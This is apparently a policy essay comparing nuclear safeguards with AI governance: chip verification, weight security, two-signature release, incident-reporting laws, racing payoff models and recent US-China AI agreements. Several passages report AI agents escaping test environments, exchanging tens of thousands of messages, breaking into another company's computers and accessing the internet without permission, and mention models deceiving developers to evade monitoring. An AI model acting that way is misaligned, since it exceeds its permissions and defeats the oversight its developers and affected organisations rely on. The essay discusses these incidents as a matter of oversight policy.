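Nuclear history supports this argument more than people sometimes notice. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the knowledge needed to build a bomb became public early. About two dozen countries still keep some ability to build one as a hedge, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. Controls can help even after the knowledge has spread, provided that some necessary ingredient remains scarce and governments have other reasons not to build a bomb.

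AI chips are in one way easier to track than plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one and check their serial numbers. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may process eight tonnes of plutonium a year, mostly in liquid form, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms. That is enough for ten bombs, since the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for one. Chip inspections would still have to be thorough, because a forbidden project that needed 20,000 chips would use only 0.4 per cent of the chips in a country that had five million.

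Finding undeclared chips is harder. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than nuclear material. Inspectors would have to look for the electricity and cooling that a large data centre needs, but a government could spread its chips among several ordinary-looking sites.

Safeguards modelled on nuclear ones are weakest after training, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run the model without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel for this. Someone who stole a bomb design would still need plutonium, whereas stolen weights are close to the finished product. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run and whether they could train a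 better model, but they could not get the weights back.

Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that chips will remain a bottleneck. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power to catch equally dangerous projects, and each reduction would bring more harmless projects under inspection.

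Belfield's proposal is also politically difficult, because someone has to decide whose regulation is good enough, and the countries that control the chip supply would be tempted to favour themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is also in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China is unlikely to accept a chip agreement that makes its present disadvantage permanent.

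### How much checking is enough

Verification may be more feasible than these problems suggest. Mauricio Baker studied where nuclear verification had succeeded and failed. According to Hatz, Baker concluded that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as some problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Daley (2026) is less hopeful in *Proving the Negative*, which begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

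If one of 70 suspicious tremors in a year is a secret test and inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 10 per cent chance. Neither number offers much assurance. If five of the tremors are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to about 20 and 42 per cent. Inspections are therefore much better at catching a country that cheats repeatedly. That helped with nuclear weapons, because developing a new one usually takes a series of tests. It may help less with AI if a single secret training run is enough.

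Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something did not match. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing without requiring either to stop developing AI. Daley thinks this is easier to agree on than a limit.

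Even this modest agreement could be hard to keep. Daley's main claim is that solving one problem can make another worse. Records detailed enough to prove compliance may also reveal how a laboratory trains its models or where it is vulnerable. If the two sides protect their secrets by sharing less, more doubt about compliance remains. Better AI tools might reduce that doubt by finding patterns in the records, but the same tools would extract more secrets from them. Politicians who oppose the agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks.

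Cryptography could ease the conflict between verification and secrecy, since a chip might one day prove how much computing it had done without revealing what it computed. Daley accepts that this would help, but no method of verification can create a common interest in restraint. If one country thinks a short lead will give it lasting dominance, it has no reason to warn its rival. Nuclear rivals could at least tell when someone had tested a bomb, but the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that countries may be unable to see when a rival's AI project is approaching a critical threshold.

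### Locks, and who may release a model

Gibbons bases her comparison on the surety of American nuclear weapons. For AI, surety would mean guarding a model's weights, containing the model during tests and preventing anyone from releasing or using it without permission. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same protection as warheads.

AI companies have taken some steps in this direction. Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted organisations, so that they could repair security flaws before attackers found them, and OpenAI recently delayed the release of its most advanced model. But AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their products, whereas armed forces keep warheads in guarded bunkers. AI agents, unlike warheads, can also try to escape. Gibbons also cites the July 2026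 escape, in which OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, as evidence that surety will be harder for AI.

The number of uses matters too. The American limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions is 1 in a billion per weapon. If a model handled a billion requests a day and its safeguards failed once in a billion requests, they would fail about once a day. Most such failures would be minor, and a company can reserve its strictest checks for requests about subjects such as biological weapons. But the failures may be far from independent, because a trick that defeats the safeguards once may work on every copy of the model until someone notices.

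Some researchers have discussed an AI version of the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Such a lock could stop a model from running on unauthorised machines, though someone with a full copy of the weights might be able to remove it. Rivals might gain from sharing these locks, since each would be safer if the other's AI were under control. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that simple ideas are easy to share, but complex devices require close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because both sides risk revealing sensitive information. The difficulty Daley identified with verification therefore also applies to sharing safety technology.

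Gibbons also worries about who decides to release a model. The chief executive of an AI company can make that decision much as an American president can order a nuclear launch, but voters did not choose the executive and cannot remove them. Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the government to have the power to block the release of risky models.

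Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a column by a former American nuclear war planner, recommends dual control of AI wherever the harm would be irreversible, and a named person accountable for each decision. American nuclear command is an odd model for shared authority, because the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Better precedents are the two-person rule, which prevents anyone below the president from acting alone, and the nuclear-armed countries where more than one leader must approve an attack.

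A government could require two signatures before a company releases a model, even if disputes about computing thresholds and treaties remain unsettled. The second signature would need to come from outside the company, because two executives whose pay depends on the launch are a weaker safeguard than two officers in a missile silo, who gain nothing by turning their keys. Publishing a model's weights deserves the most caution, because a company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

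### Incident reports and audits

The safeguards furthest along are ordinary laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

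Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws resemble the regulation of nuclear power and aviation, where private companies run dangerous equipment and public officials check how they run it. The nuclear comparison is strongest here because many of its usual problems disappear. For example, a state can write such a law without asking a rival to disarm. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

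Reports could also show how often a minor AI failure becomes a serious one, because AI systems fail often enough to estimate the rate. Nobody can work out that rate for nuclear false alarms. If developers reported 1,000 cases of a model getting past a barrier, and in ten of them it reached another organisation's computers, regulators would know that about one case in 100 goes that far. They could then treat a rise in minor failures as a warning before anything serious happened.

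That works only if companies report the minor cases. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A repeat of the July escape, which hurt nobody, might not qualify. Hatz cites a study by Ortega that recommends developers decide in advance which events they must report. That list should include close calls that do no harm.

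Nuclear regulators expect a company to show that its plant is safe before the plant operates, and some researchers want AI developers to prove in the same way that certain risks are below a fixed limit. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no one has comparable figures for the internal parts of a large model. An auditor can therefore check an AI company's security and procedures much more confidently than its claims about what the model will do. Some studies in Hatz's review propose dividing the work accordingly, with private auditors examining governance and security under public supervision and a public body testing the models for dangerous abilities.

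None of these laws lets American or Chinese regulators inspect laboratories in the other country. They make accidents less likely at the companies they cover, but may do little to reassure a rival that fears what those companies are building.

### Which differences matter for which safeguard

Each difference between AI and nuclear weapons makes some nuclear safeguards much less useful for AI but has very little effect on others. Critics usually cite these differences as reasons to abandon the whole comparison.

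| Difference | Safeguards it weakens | Safeguards it leaves mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| People can copy AI software | Chip controls and locks, once the weights have leaked or a company has published them | Guarding weights before release; limits on training the next model |
| Private companies develop AI | Military custody of the kind that protects warheads | Audits, licences and incident reports, which already apply to private power stations and airlines |
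| AI has uses across the economy | Inspections that must separate peaceful work from dangerous work; broad limits on chips | Bans on particular uses, such as letting AI order a nuclear launch |
| AI advances quickly | New treaties and agencies; fixed limits on computing power | Reporting deadlines; outside approval before each release |
| AI has had no event like Hiroshima | Agreements that require rivals to give up an advantage | Precautions that one company or country can take alone |

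Horowitz and Kahn mainly stress that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. A country either has a working bomb or does not, so a treaty can aim to stop it from getting one. AI adds to a country's strength by degrees, in hospitals and factories as well as in armies, and a government that gave it up would lose a great deal besides weapons. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a nuclear framework raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

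Their argument is convincing against a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI in general. It is weaker against rules for the few companies that train frontier models, since regulators can treat those companies differently from a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Sector rules could also miss an agent that escapes during a test. It would not yet have entered any sector, so medical and banking regulators would have no reason to watch it.

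A RAND report compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Using several comparisons may make people less likely to assume that AI closely resembles any one of them. The choice of comparison can greatly affect the conclusion, because governments kept close control of nuclear material but largely failed to stop encryption software from spreading.

AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, but this may matter less than it seems. The Baruch Plan failed despite the bombings of 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years after them. The bombings did mean, however, that negotiators never had to persuade anyone that the danger was real.

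### Whether the nuclear order deserves copying

All these proposals assume that the nuclear safeguards worked well enough to be worth adapting. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval carried in Russian, disputes this. It argues that the comparison with AI credits the nuclear order with successes that are disputed and may not last. It also argues that other causes often did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of the bomb. Libya, for instance, gave up its programme under long pressure from the United States and Britain. China and France, which the treaty recognises as nuclear states, did not join until 1992. On the absence of nuclear war, the essay cites the same close calls of October 1962 whose outcome Pelopidas attributes to luck.

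Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, also covers its argument about public support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and accessed the internet without permission. The essay argues that these incidents are unlikely to produce the lasting pressure that an oversight system needs, but that the world must not wait for a disaster and that AI will require its own system.

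*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) takes the opposite view of the nuclear record. It treats alliances, early-warning systems, treaties and export controls as one regime, which it calls "remarkably successful" because few countries got the bomb, nuclear powers fought no direct wars and nobody used a nuclear weapon after 1945. The claim about wars is wrong, since India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999 and again in May 2025. The other two claims are correct, but they do not show that the regime caused those outcomes.

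The *Foreign Affairs* essay is therefore right that the nuclear order as a whole is a doubtful model, but some parts of it have more evidence behind them than others. One-point safety worked in the crashes at Palomares and Thule, whereas the evidence that treaties prevented war is much weaker. Plans for AI have often borrowed first from the treaties and the IAEA, although the engineering and the domestic rules have a better record and don't require a rival's consent.

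## Whether managing AI risk requires agreement about the risk

A government can require its own companies to undergo audits and report incidents, but it needs a rival's cooperation to slow the rival's AI projects without threats. The two governments may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some writers think rivals will not accept serious limits until they agree about the danger. Others think rivals will never agree, and that governments should choose policies that don't depend on agreement.

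### Leaders who understand the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they say that a government that understood this would have no reason to rush ahead. It would want a treaty banning superintelligence and would help enforce it out of fear for its own survival.

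Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect countries to break such a treaty imagine that superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They accept that a reckless state might take that risk, but they think these odds are wrong because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose does not require every leader to agree about the danger. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and several other powers believed that their survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence, and said they would defend themselves against any attempt, a leader who thought the danger was imaginary would probably still not try to build one. The treaty would need monitoring, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing it could mean military action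 or even war.

Their nuclear precedents are weaker than their main argument. They say that North Korea built a bomb in defiance of international law but has not used it, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. North Korea would also face American retaliation if it used the bomb, however, so its restraint does not show that understanding a danger is enough to prevent it. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but Iran, unlike the countries most likely to build a superintelligence, had no nuclear weapons.

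Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND require less agreement. According to Hatz, they think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see the benefits of collective restraint. Two governments could meet that condition without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They would need to agree roughly on which AI projects make both of them less safe, and each would need to expect to be better off if both stopped those projects.

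The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed despite shared alarm about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe studied that failure and conclude, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply. A government that cheated in 1946 might have ended up with a bomb its rivals lacked, but they think a government that cheated on a superintelligence treaty would only destroy itself. The reply works only if leaders are confident that they would lose control of the superintelligence.

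### When racing looks worthwhile

Suppose a government can either race to build a superintelligence or hold back, and that its rival will hold back if it does. Racing brings a gain of V if it goes well and a loss of L if the government loses control, which has probability p. Restraint is worth R. Racing pays if

(1 − p)V − pL > R

which is the same as p < (V − R)/(V + L). With V = 100, L = 1,000 and R = 50, the threshold is 50/1,100, or about 4.5 per cent.

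The reckless leader whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe is almost at this threshold. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 45 (95 − 50), slightly less than restraint. With a 4 per cent chance, it is worth 56 (96 − 40), so the leader races. One percentage point changes the decision, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely.

The answer also depends on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be. If L were 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.5 per cent, and if L were 100, it would be 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need to settle the size of L because they think disaster is close to certain, and once p passes 50 per cent, racing is not worthwhile in this example even for a leader who sets L at zero.

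The same numbers support their argument about a coalition. A leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent values racing at 99 − 10 = 89. If other powers threatened to stop the project and impose a loss of 200, a 14 per cent chance of success would be enough to make restraint the better choice. But that leader might be the president of the United States or China, and then the threat would carry all the risks of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

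AI researchers' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of 4.5 per cent. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median among the 1,321 who answered was 5 per cent, while some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. At least half of the answers favour restraint in this example, and most of the rest favour racing.

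In the 2026 study, people attending a public event at Harvard answered a similar question before the event, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years or more between the surveys. But the gap between the two groups' answers is far larger than the difference that would change the decision to race.

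*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to worry more once they understand the argument. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

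In the same survey, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could agree with that whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so those who agreed may still differ widely on how large the risk is.

### Why nuclear rivals could disagree more safely

Nuclear rivals could disagree widely about the chance of retaliation and both still hold back, because even a small chance was enough to deter them. For AI, the level of risk that would persuade a government to stop lies in the middle of the range of expert estimates, so a similar disagreement could lead one government to stop and the other to race.

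Nuclear rivals could also correct each other's mistakes about retaliation. A government that wants its rival to believe its threat can build missiles and submarines that the rival can count. If a developer loses control of its AI, the harm comes from its own system, so a rival cannot make that danger more convincing by deploying anything. Evidence of the danger has to come from experiments and incidents, which experts interpret differently.

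Warnings from a rival are suspect too, because the rival benefits if the other side heeds them. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Trump told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A sincere Chinese warning about loss of control might only have strengthened his suspicion.

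Two governments that agree about the danger may still race if they distrust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs meant only to rank the outcomes. In the version that favours racing, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next allow for the extra danger of a race by cutting the payoff to 1 when both sides race. Racing is still better whatever the rival does. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, so they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Holding back is now as good as racing if the rival also holds back, but still worse if the rival races. In their example, doubts about dominance weaken the case for racing more than the extra danger does.

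Suppose both governments also come to believe that racing alone is dangerous, and value it at 2. Each would now prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Taken literally, these numbers make restraint worth 3r and racing worth 2r + (1 − r) to a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability r. Restraint is better only if r is above one half. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still race, because each thought the other had not understood it.

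### Policies that do not depend on the odds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect experts to settle the argument about AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They think estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, nor a precise model, as poker players do for the odds of a hand.

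Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that compromise will help with the most disputed policies, because a measure that reduces one danger can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw could expose them all. Publishing models would let more people build defences, but it could release a superintelligence that nobody could control.

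"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments build resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. Many of the policies it proposes are "no regret" ones, which should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government.

A small extension of the racing example explains why people who disagree can support such policies. Suppose a safeguard costs a government 1 and removes a tenth of its chance of losing 1,000. The safeguard is worth having if

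0.1 × p × 1,000 > 1

which means that p is above 1 per cent. Officials who put the risk at 2 per cent and at 20 per cent would both adopt the safeguard, although they would disagree about whether to race. Governments can therefore take cheap precautions while the argument over expensive ones continues.

A government that focuses on resilience must still decide whether to race, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. If it goes ahead, it acts as if the risk were below its threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent, but that is itself a confident judgement about the odds, and much of their advice depends on it. They concede that some of their preferred measures, including the release of open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

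Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they expect organisations to test a system in less critical settings long before giving it power over important decisions, so that dangerous behaviour leads to a redesign. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. This weakens their argument, because the harm came from the stage that was supposed to catch the problem.

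Liability is another way to manage risk without agreeing about it. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, whatever regulators think the odds are. Hatz cites Trout's study of nuclear power law, which often makes the plant's operator liable, caps how much it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

These limits exist because a large enough accident would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose an AI company has assets of $500 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $5 billion. Liability therefore gives it good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but far too little reason to prevent the largest ones. An insurer would need to estimate the risk before setting a premium, so insurance does not avoid the disagreement about the risk.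 A domestic liability law also cannot restrain a rival government's own AI project.

### Misuse and fear of a rival's dominance

A government that dismisses loss of control over AI as science fiction may still fear that terrorists will use AI to attack its power grid, or that a rival will use AI to dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, including misuse and preventive war, and point out that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Rivals might therefore cooperate without agreeing about loss of control.

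Misuse is the more promising basis for cooperation. Criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose if more countries got nuclear weapons. The two governments need only agree that outsiders could do serious harm with AI and that a particular precaution would help. They could still quarrel over the precaution, since a ban on publishing model weights, for example, would most hurt the country whose companies compete by giving their models away.

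Different fears can even lead to the same decision about racing. Imagine that Washington puts the risk of losing control at 6 per cent and ignores misuse, while Beijing puts loss of control at 1 per cent and catastrophic misuse at 5 per cent. If these risks are independent, Beijing's total risk is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%

If either disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the total risk is above the 4.5 per cent threshold for both governments, and they hold back. Suppose Beijing then guards its models well enough to reduce the risk of misuse to 1 per cent. Its total risk falls to about 2 per cent, and racing now looks worthwhile, though Washington's fear has not changed. An agreement that rests on different fears can therefore fail when one side finds an easier way than restraint to reduce the risk it fears.

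Fear of a rival's dominance is more likely to start a race than to prevent one. In the original example, restraint was worth 50 because the rival also held back. A government that expects its rival to race and win might value restraint at −500. The threshold then rises to 600/1,100, or about 55 per cent, so the government would race even if it thought it had a 50 per cent chance of losing control.

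American officials have often reasoned from this fear. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a rule on AI exports, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

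The idea behind MAIM is that the fear of being dominated can produce restraint if each side can stop the other. But MAIM replaces one agreement with another, because it works only if the main governments already believe that superintelligence is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that leaders would have to expect sabotage or escalation if they went ahead with building it, and that this expectation would depend mostly on what they thought their rivals believed about advanced AI. A leader who considered superintelligence a fantasy, and thought the other side did too, would not expect an attack.

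### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have reached several agreements about AI without sharing a view of its dangers. In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. They only needed to believe that people should make this decision, and as far as anyone knows, neither government gave up anything it wanted.

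They did not have to define human control either. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what states mean by terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". It argues that the lack of a shared understanding is slowing the development of norms on AI in nuclear forces.

In May 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had issued no similar statement by the time the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By mid-September, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Axios's *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The two sides then discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese,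 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American interest in talks. They thought Washington feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. Trump, for his part, said that China wanted to stop American progress. He and the commentators each thought the other country wanted to talk because it was losing.

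On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super" to "artificial" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Before the summit he had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's report of the same title.

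Trump could agree to the channel anyway, because it does not limit what either country can build. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48 reported in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) that Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A leader can want early warning of both without thinking that AI might cause human extinction.

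The disagreement may matter more once an incident occurs. The White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose one government reports every escape from a test environment and the other reports only escapes that do damage. If the stricter government later discovers an escape that its rival never mentioned, it may suspect a cover-up even though the rival saw nothing worth reporting. To avoid this, the two sides have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, even if they disagree about the odds of a catastrophe.

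Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods requires more trust than an alert does, because a good test for dangerous abilities may reveal what a country's models can do. Trump had said in September that he was not looking to open up American AI to China while the United States was ahead.

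Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. The United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the meeting, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures, according to the Straits Times report *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

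The table compares these agreements with a mutual halt to superintelligence projects, which neither government has proposed.

| Agreement | What both sides must believe | What they can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launches, 2024 | People should make the decision to launch | The risk from AI elsewhere; the exact meaning of human control |
| Dialogue on superintelligence, September 2026 | Talking is worth the small cost | Whether the main danger is the technology or the rival |
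| Incident channel, September 2026 | Some AI incidents could harm or alarm the other country | How likely a catastrophe is |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Some unspecified limits would be useful | What the limits are and whom they bind |
| A mutual halt (hypothetical) | Racing is not worth the risk, and the other side will also stop | The exact size of the risk and which danger matters most |

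The four real agreements support the view that rivals can take precautions that require little sacrifice while they disagree. They do not test the claim by Boudreaux and colleagues, because neither country has yet had to give up an AI project it wanted. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". To accept a mutual halt, he would have to worry more about losing control of AI or expect less benefit from winning, and he would also have to trust China to stop.
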